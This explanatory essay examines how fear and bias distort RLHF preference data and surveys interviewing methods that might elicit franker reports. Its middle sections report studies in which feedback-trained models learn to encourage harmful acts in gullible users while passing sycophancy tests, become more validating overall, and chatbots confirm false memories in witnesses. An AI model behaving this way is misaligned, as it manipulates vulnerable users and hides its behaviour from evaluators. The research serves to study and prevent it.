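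The pull towards agreement looks weaker in actual preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to rate how strongly each answer in three public collections of human choices validated what the user had said. The table compares the answer people chose with the one they rejected.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
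|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if the request were theirs | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The first two shares are larger than the 53% in the worked example, and the third is only slightly smaller, so hard optimisation could turn all three preferences into large effects. But much of the preference was reasonable, because people often favoured agreement when the user was right.

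The results differed between datasets in the more worrying cases, where the user was wrong. When someone made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. As the stakes of the user's claim rose, the lead grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

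This contrast is what we would expect if having a real stake made people want agreement, since Chatbot Arena's visitors ask their own questions and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only pretend to. But it could equally come from the different questions and models in the two collections. The grader also rated how serious the claim was, not how the person felt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. They add that even justified preferences might mislead a reward model, because it could learn from many cases of deserved agreement to score agreement itself highly.

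### Swapping the labels on purpose

Wu, who found that raters seldom object when their choices are swapped, also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the recorded choices in the HH-RLHF training data, which has about 161,000 pairs of answers. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the resulting data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

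Signal strength is the average gap between the scores of the answers people chose and those they rejected. It fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Accuracy, or how often the chosen answer scored higher, hardly changed. In the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

The two measures give different results because random swaps shrink a preference without reversing it. If 73% of people prefer one answer and a tenth of the labels are swapped, about 68% of the labels will favour that answer. The gap in scores falls from 0.99 to 0.77, but the same answer still scores higher. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so a developer who relied on it could miss a lot of damage.

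Errors on close pairs did far more harm than errors on pairs with large gaps in score. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, Wu found, nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, the swaps on close pairs reversed 40% of its preferences, close to the 44% reversed by swapping half of all the labels at random, which leaves only noise.

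This result is surprising because a reward model gets its largest penalties from confident predictions that turn out wrong, so swaps on clear-cut pairs might be expected to do more damage. Wu suggests that close pairs supply much of what a reward model learns, but two small models and one dataset are not enough to establish that. If the result holds more widely, it matters for emotional feedback, because fear seems more likely to sway a choice between two decent answers than to make someone prefer a terrible one.

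Wu also tested the effect of using a damaged reward model to choose answers. A model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each damaged reward model picked the answer it scored highest from groups of increasing size. Wu then scored the picks with the undamaged reward model. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were wrong and vanished when half were. Yet the damaged reward models' own scores kept rising as the groups grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. With half the labels swapped, the scores mostly tracked length, with longer answers getting higher scores.

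Wu swapped these labels artificially. The uniform swaps imitate careless clicking and favour neither answer, so they can't show how a reward model would respond if the errors all favoured reassurance. In the worked example, a net change of only three choices in a hundred created a lead, whereas random swaps on an evenly split pair would have changed nothing. A closer test would reverse labels only where the change favoured the more comforting answer, then check how the trained model responded to people with worrying symptoms.

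### Telling a bias from a preference

A developer who suspects fear in the data can't easily subtract it, because the reward model learned a single number that combines fear with preference. A gap of 0.12 in favour of reassurance might be all fear, all preference, or a preference of 0.5 for the test outweighed by 0.62 of fear. All three predict that 53% of people will choose reassurance, so collecting more choices of the same kind would only confirm the 53%, without showing which explanation is right.

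*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It divides a person into what they want and a "planner" that turns those wants into actions and contains all their biases and mistakes. Any set of wants fits any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner. The man who picks the reassuring answer may want comfort and be good at getting it, want good medical advice and be too frightened to choose it, or even want the worst possible advice and be very bad at finding it.

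Nobody would believe that last explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account that fits the behaviour doesn't rule out such explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person, and some absurd accounts are among the shortest. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Another is that whatever the person does is exactly what they want. Both need little more than a record of the behaviour, while a realistic account also has to describe how fear, forgetfulness and hope affect people. The realistic account is also about as long as its reverse, in which the person has the opposite wants and always aims for the opposite of what they want.

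The proof depends on which programming language we use to measure length, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but can't prove, that their conclusion holds for any reasonable one. We can still work out what a person wants, and we constantly do, by assuming for example that people don't want to die of a treatable cancer and that panic makes them choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that such assumptions have to come from outside the record of choices. RLHF already assumes that choices are a noisy guide to what people want, and this leads it to treat a steady fear as a preference.

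In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether watching someone for longer would help. They model a person who repeatedly chooses between options, learns from the results, and sometimes mistakes a failure for a success. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose the man tries various ointments for his supposed piles. One works 20% of the time, but he counts half its failures as successes, so it seems to him to work 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% of the time. He will buy it as often as a man who judges his results accurately and whose ointment works 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of data on their purchases is enough to distinguish the two men. In simulations, several statistical methods did no better than chance at telling them apart.

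The result assumes that both men start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, and that the observer doesn't know how well the ointment works. In the simulations, an observer who could also see the real results gradually worked out who was biased. Similarly, a doctor who knows that three weeks of bleeding calls for a test has information that the man's choice between the two chatbot answers doesn't contain.

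An observer who can intervene may also do better if the bias grows with belief. Some people show this kind of confirmation bias, overlooking more failures the more they already trust a remedy. If the observer makes the remedy fail repeatedly, an unbiased person will give up on it while a biased one carries on. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types fairly reliably. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures would drive most real users away, and that nobody should fabricate results to test people. They don't know which tests would expose someone like the ointment buyer, who overlooks a fixed share of failures whatever he believes. They also leave open whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias.

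### Whether a model learns whom to reassure

A reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, so a policy can learn to treat different people differently. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how much a policy would do this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Meta's openly available Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by AI models.

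In one set of conversations, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Some gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged them, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. The users who rewarded encouragement were described as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the most approval because it pleases both groups. It is also hard to detect, since the model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

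Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can learn only what pleases raters on average. Raters who hold the conversations themselves are an exception, since their messages can reveal something about them. Users' messages always contain such clues, and a frightened man's message may contain many.

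That experiment made the clues easy to find, but real users don't come with a description of their character. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of weak clues in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained the openly available model Qwen2.5-7B on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum on personal disputes that Cheng and colleagues had used. The forum's readers had blamed the poster in half of these and cleared the poster in the other half.

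The models lowered their standard for agreeing with anyone, rather than learning to single out the people who wanted validation. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of users who wanted validation raised the rate at which the models sided with people at fault by three to four percentage points. Training without such users left that rate at its starting level of about 34%. The models also sided more often with people who had done nothing wrong, although they could still tell those people's posts from the posts of people at fault as well as before.

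Asking the models for honesty made little difference. In the runs where a quarter or half of the training users wanted validation, the models sided with people at fault about 13 percentage points more often than before training. When the post ended by asking to be told directly about any wrongdoing, the increase was 11 points. If frightened users' feedback affected a medical chatbot in the same way, a calm woman who asked for a frank opinion about her bleeding would also get a more soothing answer.

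When the simulated users stated during training what they wanted, the models did learn to target those who asked for validation. They sided with these users at least 96% of the time, whether or not the users were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because a model targets the users it can identify and otherwise adjusts its behaviour towards everyone. Zhang and colleagues used AI judges to classify the answers, though two people who labelled 150 of them mostly agreed with the judges. The size of the effect varied considerably between training runs, and neither team tested real users.

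Many chatbots now keep notes on their users or remember earlier conversations, so a model can use more than the current message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without retraining them. They found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even when it had been with a different person.

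## Asking in ways that bring out fuller and franker reports

A developer can't remove the effect of fear from a choice someone has already made, but may be able to get a better report to begin with. Doctors, detectives and survey researchers have tried many ways to do this, some as simple as changing one word. Each method suits a particular distortion. For example, helping a man remember when his bleeding began is no use if he already remembers but doesn't want to say.

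### Things people leave out

An open question, such as "What's been happening?", lets people answer in their own words. A closed question gives them answers to choose from, even if only yes and no. Open questions suggest fewer ideas to people, but people can easily leave out what they have forgotten, think irrelevant or want to avoid.

After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who chose from a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy, compared with 35% of those who had to think of an issue themselves. The list may have reminded some people of what they cared about and steered others away from issues that weren't on it.

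Closed questions also make it harder to hide a fact. If a chatbot asks the man whether either of his parents had bowel cancer, he has to lie to conceal that his father did, but he can answer "What's been happening?" truthfully without mentioning his father. Interviewers usually ask open questions first and specific ones last, because people can tell from specific questions what the interviewer expects to hear.

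Patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care appointment, according to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, but an opening such as "What can I do for you today?" often brings out only one. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested a follow-up question with 20 American family doctors and 224 patients. Patients listed their concerns beforehand, and the researchers filmed the appointments. Each doctor saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask later patients after hearing their main problem, either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else" in place of "anything else".

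In usual appointments, 37% of patients with more than one concern left with a significant one unaddressed. Asking whether there was "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, while asking about "anything else" was not clearly better than usual care. A US government summary, *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, reports that 90% of patients with more than one concern said yes to "something", compared with 53% for "anything". Neither question made appointments longer. English speakers tend to use "any" in negative sentences, such as "I don't have any pain", so "anything else?" may sound as if the doctor expects a no.

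The result is striking for a one-word change, but the comparison is small. If about 40% of patients had more than one concern, as the summary suggests, only about 60 such patients in total were asked one question or the other.

A British trial with 21 doctors and 320 patients found no such difference. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues had doctors ask patients whether they had "any" or "some" other concerns to discuss. Only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising something they had planned to raise, so there was little room for a better question to help. Patients often brought up further concerns without prompting. "Are there some other concerns?" also sounds slightly odd in English. Leydon and colleagues suggest that asking early may matter more than the exact word. Appointments in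 the "some" group were 1.4 minutes longer on average. They don't consider this meaningful, but it is a noticeable part of a ten-minute appointment.

In the American trial, neither question affected how often patients raised concerns they hadn't listed beforehand. The successful question therefore helped people who already had something to say and needed a chance to say it. It may not help people who have decided to withhold something.

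A form that patients fill in before an appointment can help them raise difficult subjects. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes a patient with lupus who suspected her liver was causing the pain in her side, but worried that saying so would look like telling the doctor what to think. Specific questions on the form made patients like her feel they had permission to mention such things. The questions still need careful wording. In *Engaging older adults in diagnostic safety*, older people who were shown a similar form objected to "what are you worried about" because patients might not want to admit to being worried. It was replaced with "is there anything else going on?"

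An AI can ask follow-up questions much more cheaply than a doctor can. In an experiment with 2,243 American adults, reported in Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, a chatbot that asked up to three follow-up questions about immigration and tariffs drew fuller answers than a standard survey. But people who have to explain an opinion may think of new arguments and may end up with a different opinion from the one they started with.

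### Embarrassment and the person listening

People are often franker when they don't have to tell an interviewer their answers. Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith asked more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, about sex and other sensitive subjects for *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996). Some people answered an interviewer, and others entered their own answers on a computer. Men usually report more sexual partners of the opposite sex than women do, although the two totals should be nearly equal across a whole population. The gap tended to narrow when people entered their own answers, which suggests that those answers were more accurate but doesn't show which sex had been misreporting.

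In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2010) randomly assigned recent graduates to be asked about their academic experiences by a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a website. They then checked the answers against university records. Graduates admitted more on the website than to the interviewer, and their answers there matched the records better. The automated system came between the two. But privacy doesn't always make people candid. Women in the VOICE trial overstated their use of the HIV drugs to computers as well as to interviewers.

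Unlike a form, though, a friendly interviewer can put a nervous person at ease. Researchers at the University of Southern California tried to combine the two with a "virtual human", an animated woman on a screen who asked questions aloud, nodded and offered sympathy. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) told some people that she was fully automated and others that a person in another room was controlling her. They also varied whether a person really was in control, independently of what they told people.

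People who believed she was automated reported less fear of being judged, with an average score of 16.5 against 18.6, and did less to make a good impression. Whether she really was automated made no difference to either measure. In a fuller account of the experiment, also from 2014, Lucas and colleagues reported that observers rated the people who believed she was automated as more willing to disclose. But the analysis covered only 154 of the 239 people recruited, partly because the researchers dropped those who hadn't believed what they were told. Nobody had independent facts to check the answers against.

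Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, then tried the virtual interviewer on 24 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from Afghanistan. Out of three symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, the Guard members reported an average of 0.79 to the interviewer, 0.33 on an anonymous form and 0.25 on the official form that goes into their military records. In a second study of 126 serving and former troops, the averages were 1.21 to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was clear only among people with milder symptoms.

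The interviewer asked people to talk about each symptom, while the form had them tick yes or no, so the chance to explain may have mattered more than her sympathy. Everyone also filled in the anonymous form before meeting her, and this order may have affected their answers. Without a clinical diagnosis to compare with, we can't be sure the extra symptoms were real. Researchers often treat more disclosure as more honesty when the subject is embarrassing, which is reasonable for soldiers with a career to protect but less so for someone claiming compensation.

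Studies of chatbots have had mixed results. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Everyone was given the same conversation, with either a doctor in the room, a doctor typing on a computer or a chatbot. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.8 for the doctor in the room, 4.2 for the doctor on the computer and 3.9 for the chatbot. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

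That experiment is weak evidence about what people would do, because nobody had a secret to tell. Many of those reading the typed conversation with a doctor also seem to have thought they were dealing with a machine. Their average agreement with a statement to that effect was 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.9 in the chatbot group. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a machine always feels safer. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a 22-person experiment that found more disclosure to a chatbot introduced as human.

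People can also say too much. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive subject, and oversharing was common. Letting people edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help reduced identifying information without making the answers less useful. But when someone is describing an illness, editing risks removing their family history along with their name.

### Making the answer sound ordinary

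An interviewer can try to make an admission easier by suggesting that plenty of people have done the same thing. For many years, the main academic survey of American elections began its question about voting by mentioning that many people hadn't been able to vote because they were ill, weren't registered or didn't have time. Some people who hadn't voted still said they had.

Holbrook and Krosnick note that earlier attempts to relieve the social pressure to claim to have voted mostly failed. They add that nobody had checked whether those attempts reduced the pressure, so the failures don't prove that pressure was unimportant. Changing the available answers worked better. In a 2002 experiment by Brian Duff and colleagues, reported turnout fell by about eight percentage points when people could choose answers such as "I usually vote, but didn't this time". An excuse among the answers may help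 more than one in the question's introduction because people can use it to describe themselves.

Normalising wording can also create a new error. If a chatbot says most people put off a test like this, a frightened man may find it easier to admit he has put it off. He may also conclude that waiting is normal and wait longer. That risk is more acceptable in a survey than in a medical chatbot, because survey researchers want an answer and don't usually give advice.

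### Hiding one answer among many

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to protect people who answer truthfully. In one later version, each person privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "Have you lied to your doctor about how much you drink?"

1. Anyone who rolls a one says yes, whatever the truth is.
2. Anyone who rolls a six says no, whatever the truth is.
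3. Everyone else answers truthfully.

The interviewer never sees the die, so a yes might mean only that someone rolled a one. But the interviewer knows how often the die forces an answer and can work out the true share for the group:

share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

If 30% say yes, the true share who have lied to their doctor is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. Of 1,000 people, about 167 would say yes because their roll required it, and about 133 because they were answering truthfully.

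The protection is only partial, because a yes still makes it more likely that a person lied. In this example, 56% of those who said yes had lied to their doctor, compared with 20% of everyone. Forcing more answers would protect people better but make the estimate noisier. The table shows this trade-off when the true share is 20% and the forced answers are split equally between yes and no. The last column gives the number of people needed to match the precision of asking 1,000 people directly.

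| Share who answer truthfully | Chance that a person who says yes has lied to a doctor | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 83% | 1,370 |
| Two-thirds | 56% | 2,950 |
| Half | 43% | 5,690 |
| One-third | 33% | 13,500 |

The calculation assumes that people follow the instructions, and many don't. Someone who rolls a one and has never lied to a doctor has to say yes to something embarrassing and untrue. If one person in ten says no whatever the die shows, the share saying yes falls from 30% to 27%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 15.5%. That would still be closer to the truth than the result of a direct question, if half the people who had lied to a doctor lied again when asked. But the interviewer couldn't tell how many people had ignored the die.

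When researchers can check the truth, the gains are sometimes small. Felix Wolter and Peter Preisendörfer interviewed people in Germany whom courts had convicted of minor offences. About 58% admitted having a conviction when asked directly and about 60% did with randomised response, a difference that could be due to chance. Indirect methods can also overestimate. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann (2017) tested a related method with questions to which almost nobody should have answered yes, such as whether they had received an organ transplant. The method estimated that up to 8% had. Some people had presumably misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly, and researchers who assumed that higher estimates were more honest would have counted those mistakes as a success.

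### Helping a witness remember

The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help people recall forgotten details, which neither privacy nor rolling a die can do. It rests on the idea that people remember more when they think back to the circumstances of an event, and that if one way of trying to recall a detail fails, another may work. A full version goes roughly as follows:

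1. The interviewer puts the witness at ease, explains that she should do most of the talking and asks her not to guess.
2. The witness pictures the scene again, including where she was standing, what she could hear and how she felt.
3. She describes everything she remembers, even if it seems trivial or incomplete, and the interviewer doesn't interrupt.
4. The interviewer asks about things she has mentioned, starting with open questions.
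5. She goes through the event again in a different way, perhaps backwards or from where someone else was standing.
6. The interviewer repeats the account so that she can correct it or add to it.

Amina Memon, Christian Meissner and Joanne Fraser (2010) combined 25 years of experiments comparing the cognitive interview with other interviews. Witnesses in cognitive interviews gave many more correct details (effect size 1.20) and slightly more incorrect ones (0.24). If scores follow a bell curve, the average witness in a cognitive interview gave more correct details than 88% of witnesses in the comparison interviews, and more incorrect details than 59%. Invented details showed no clear increase.

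The proportion of correct details didn't fall despite the extra errors. An earlier review of the method, by Günter Köhnken and colleagues in 1999, found that 85% of details in cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82% in standard ones. But one wrong detail, such as the colour of the getaway car, may matter more to a detective than ten correct ones. Asking witnesses to go back over the event from somebody else's position also seems to encourage guessing, and detectives often skip this step.

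The method takes time and training. In most of the experiments, volunteers had calmly watched a film or a staged event, so the results may not carry over to people who were terrified. Picturing a robbery again could bring back some of the fear, and stress while remembering usually makes memory worse. A gentle version might work well for the man with the bleeding. He could try to recall where he was when he first noticed the blood and what he had planned for that day, then check his calendar.

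### An AI interviewer that agreed with mistakes

A chatbot could guide someone through these steps, but it could also make their memories less accurate. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then answered questions in a survey, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, a third talked to a chatbot that used a language model, and a control group had no interview.

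Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One mentioned the robbers' car, though the robbers had arrived on foot. When people accepted the false detail, the conversational chatbot confirmed it and elaborated on it. It misled people on 36% of the misleading questions, about 1.7 times the rate for the survey and more than three times the rate for the control group. A week later, people who had talked to it still held about as many false memories, and they were still more confident in them than the control group was in theirs.

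The conversational chatbot and the survey asked the same misleading questions, so the chatbot probably did more harm because it approved of witnesses' answers. The detective's "Good, you identified the suspect" made witnesses more certain in much the same way. The researchers had set the chatbot up to agree, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead a witness. But a model that has learned from user ratings to confirm what people say could plausibly fail in this way.

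A cognitive interviewer tries not to introduce details or react to answers. A developer could give a chatbot the same instructions, have it interview people who had watched a film, and check their answers against the film. That would be a fairer test of AI interviewers than the misleading chatbot or a survey about how comfortable people felt. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most people said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a human, but people who feel comfortable can still give inaccurate answers.

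### Changing how raters choose

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts about people's lives, not choices between two answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to preference data. The researchers tested whether they could change how people express a preference without changing what they want. Participants learned the rules of a simple computer game in which a van earns points for reaching a destination and collecting coins, and loses points for driving further. They then saw pairs of short routes and chose the one they preferred from each pair.

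Two reasonable people can disagree about which of two clips is better. A van that wanders off to collect coins may earn more points during its clip than one heading straight for the destination, though the second van is making the better decision. The usual method of learning from preferences assumes that people compare the points earned in each clip. If they judge the decisions instead, the method misinterprets their choices.

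The researchers tried to push people towards one standard or the other. The table shows whether each change clearly moved people's choices towards the intended standard, compared with a control group.

| Change | People in each group | Points earned | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each route | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate that number | 10 | Yes | Yes |
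| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

In the last row, the ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the first alternative made a clear difference. When the researchers tried new wording in a game with an element of chance, neither question clearly had its intended effect, and one moved people towards a standard the researchers hadn't been aiming for. So it is hard to predict how a question will affect people's answers without testing it.

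Even the positive results need some caution. Ten people made 50 choices each, and the statistical tests seem to treat those choices as independent, although one person's choices tend to be alike. Showing people the numbers is also impossible in ordinary rating work, because the developer would already need to know the right scores.

When people's choices fitted the formula more closely, the AI trained on those choices usually performed better, but not always. Teaching people to count points made their choices fit more closely, yet the AI that learned from them performed worse than one that learned from the control group's choices. The researchers conclude that all the training methods improved the learned rewards, which doesn't match this result.

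### Revealing an answer or imposing one

A company that teaches raters to choose in the way an algorithm expects could end up with data that look consistent but reflect its own opinions rather than the raters'. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues openly want some of this influence over raters. They argue that even if a developer had a perfect description of how people choose, getting them to choose differently might help the algorithm learn more easily.

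That is defensible in the game, because the researchers had told everyone what was worth points. They could change how people applied the rules and then check whether the AI drove the van well. No researcher has told a frightened man how much reassurance is worth. If the company tells him to choose the answer that will best protect his health, it has already decided that health matters more than comfort. It may be right, but it can't present his choice as evidence that he agrees.

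Raters also influence the result on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. A rater might choose the answer that urges a medical test because he thinks a responsible AI should, even though he would want reassurance himself. His choice could improve a medical chatbot, but it wouldn't show which answer he prefers.

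A bare "Which do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide what the question means, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters interpret even "helpful" in different ways. A better option is to ask separate questions, such as which answer is more comforting and which would lead to a better decision. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study could tell emotional support from practical advice when asked about each. The company would still have to decide how much weight to give comfort when it trains the model, but it would make that decision openly instead of leaving it to raters' moods.

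### Methods that companies could try

The other methods in the table below are proposals for collecting preference data. Researchers have tested them on patients, witnesses or survey respondents, but those tests don't show that the methods would make people's choices between AI answers more accurate.

| Method | Possible use | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about "something else", then specific facts | A chatbot asks about other symptoms and family history before it answers | Mixed results in doctors' appointments |
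| Private answering | Users rate an answer on a separate page that only they can see | Often works in surveys |
| Randomised response | The user's phone reverses a known share of choices before sending them | Mixed results in surveys |
| Cognitive interview | A chatbot helps the user work out when a symptom began | Good results with human interviewers |
| Separate questions about comfort and accuracy | Raters or users judge each one before giving an overall choice | Rewording has been tested on routes in a game |

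Randomised response would be easy to add to a rating button. Suppose the man's phone reverses a quarter of his choices at random. If 53% of people would choose the reassuring answer, the company will see 51.5% and can calculate the original 53%. It will need about four times as many choices for the same precision. The man can then deny having made any particular choice, which might help if he is worried about an insurer. Randomising doesn't correct for fear that has changed what he believes, because the 53% already includes that effect. It also leaves his description of the bleeding in the prompt, which would interest an insurer more than his rating.

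CharacterFlywheel found that training on users' ratings can discourage the clarifying questions that would bring out missing facts. A company that added questions about family history would have to credit each one for the better answer it made possible, or exclude such questions from the ratings.

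## Changing who judges, when, and with what knowledge

A company can also ask the same question of a different person, or of the same person at a different time. The man with the bleeding wrote the prompt, chose between the answers and had to live with the result. Most remedies in this section take at least one of those roles away from him.

### Separating the author from the rater

Shapira and colleagues' author-coupling conjecture is that training will produce a more sycophantic model if the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. A rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake because she finds it kinder, even if she knows better, or because she shares the mistake and thinks the answer is right. The second reason is more likely to apply when she wrote the prompt herself, since people usually believe what they write in a prompt, while a stranger is likely to share the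 belief only if it is common.

Suppose people who believe that bleeding like this must be piles choose the answer that agrees with them 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If people with this belief rate the answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer wins with 80%. If strangers rate the answers instead and one in five shares the belief, the agreeing answer gets 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, so the correcting answer wins. But if four in five strangers share the belief, the agreeing answer still wins with 70%, and using strangers as raters achieves little.

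Nobody has tested this conjecture. A fair test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers judge the same pairs of answers, because two existing datasets would differ in their questions as well as their judges. Using strangers as judges will help less if people prefer agreement mainly out of kindness, since strangers can be kind too.

Some evidence suggests that people notice when validation becomes excessive. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Moderate validation seemed to make them see the AI as more trustworthy and competent, while excessive validation made it seem biased and less reliable. This negative effect was smaller in some relationship conflicts, where people may accept more flattery as emotional support.

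Strangers who judge a conversation may not know what the user needed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) had two people read chatbot conversations and judge whether the user's task had been completed. They agreed on 62% of labels, with a kappa of only 0.25 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). But many disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as one where the user typed only "Hi", so the low agreement isn't all due to ignorance of users' needs.

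Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to measure what users know. They collected complaints and corrections that people made in real conversations, then asked two AI models to improve the original answers with or without those comments. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comments and 70% without them. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with them and 26% without.

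An answer counted as "fixed" if another AI thought it had dealt with the comment, which gave an advantage to a model that had read the comment. When a person checked some of these verdicts, agreement was low (a kappa of 0.24). The researchers therefore also planted errors in good answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Simulated feedback on such errors raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. Checks on these verdicts showed much higher agreement (a kappa of 0.81).

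So accurate feedback is useful, but the experiment can't show how often a frightened user's feedback is accurate. Each planted error came with a correct description of what was wrong, while the man might complain that the chatbot keeps going on about cancer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also discarded about half of the real comments, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, because they applied only to the person who made them. This makes sense for training a general model, but it leaves out much of what only the user can know.

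A company could divide the work instead. The man could state what he wanted from the conversation, and a doctor could judge whether the advice was sound for someone with his symptoms. The doctor would still depend on what the man had chosen to type.

### Line-ups run by an officer who doesn't know the suspect

Other people can still influence an independent judge, which is why psychologists want police line-ups to be double-blind, run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect.

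According to *Improving Eyewitness-Identification Evidence Through Double-Blind Lineup Administration*, officers who know the suspect are more likely to give cues that steer witnesses towards the suspect. If a witness says that number three looks a bit like the robber, these officers are also more likely to treat the answer as an identification if number three is the suspect than if he is a filler. The witness's report may have been accurate, but the officer distorts it when writing it down.

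In-Mind's *Would you recognize the perpetrator?* cites a 1999 study in which false identifications could increase when the officer knew who the suspect was, and later research in which witnesses were unaware of the officer's influence. Asking witnesses whether anyone swayed them is therefore a poor safeguard. Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, which summarises a 2017 article by Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo, recommends double-blind procedures for both photo and live line-ups.

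Critics object that reforms of this kind can also reduce correct identifications. *Eyewitness Identification Reforms* replies that a correct identification obtained by suggestion shouldn't count as a success. Suppose 40 of 100 witnesses recognise a guilty suspect, and the officer's glances lead another 15 to pick him. An officer who didn't know which person was the suspect would get 40 identifications instead of 55. But the other 15 were following the officer and might have followed him just as readily to an innocent suspect, so their choices added nothing to what the police already believed.

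Blinding isn't complete protection. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, even officers who don't know who the suspect is sometimes behave in ways that could influence a witness. For example, an officer might press a hesitant witness to choose someone.

Blinding also supports recording a witness's confidence immediately, because an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't inflate that confidence by telling her she picked the suspect.

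### Hiding names and hopes from raters

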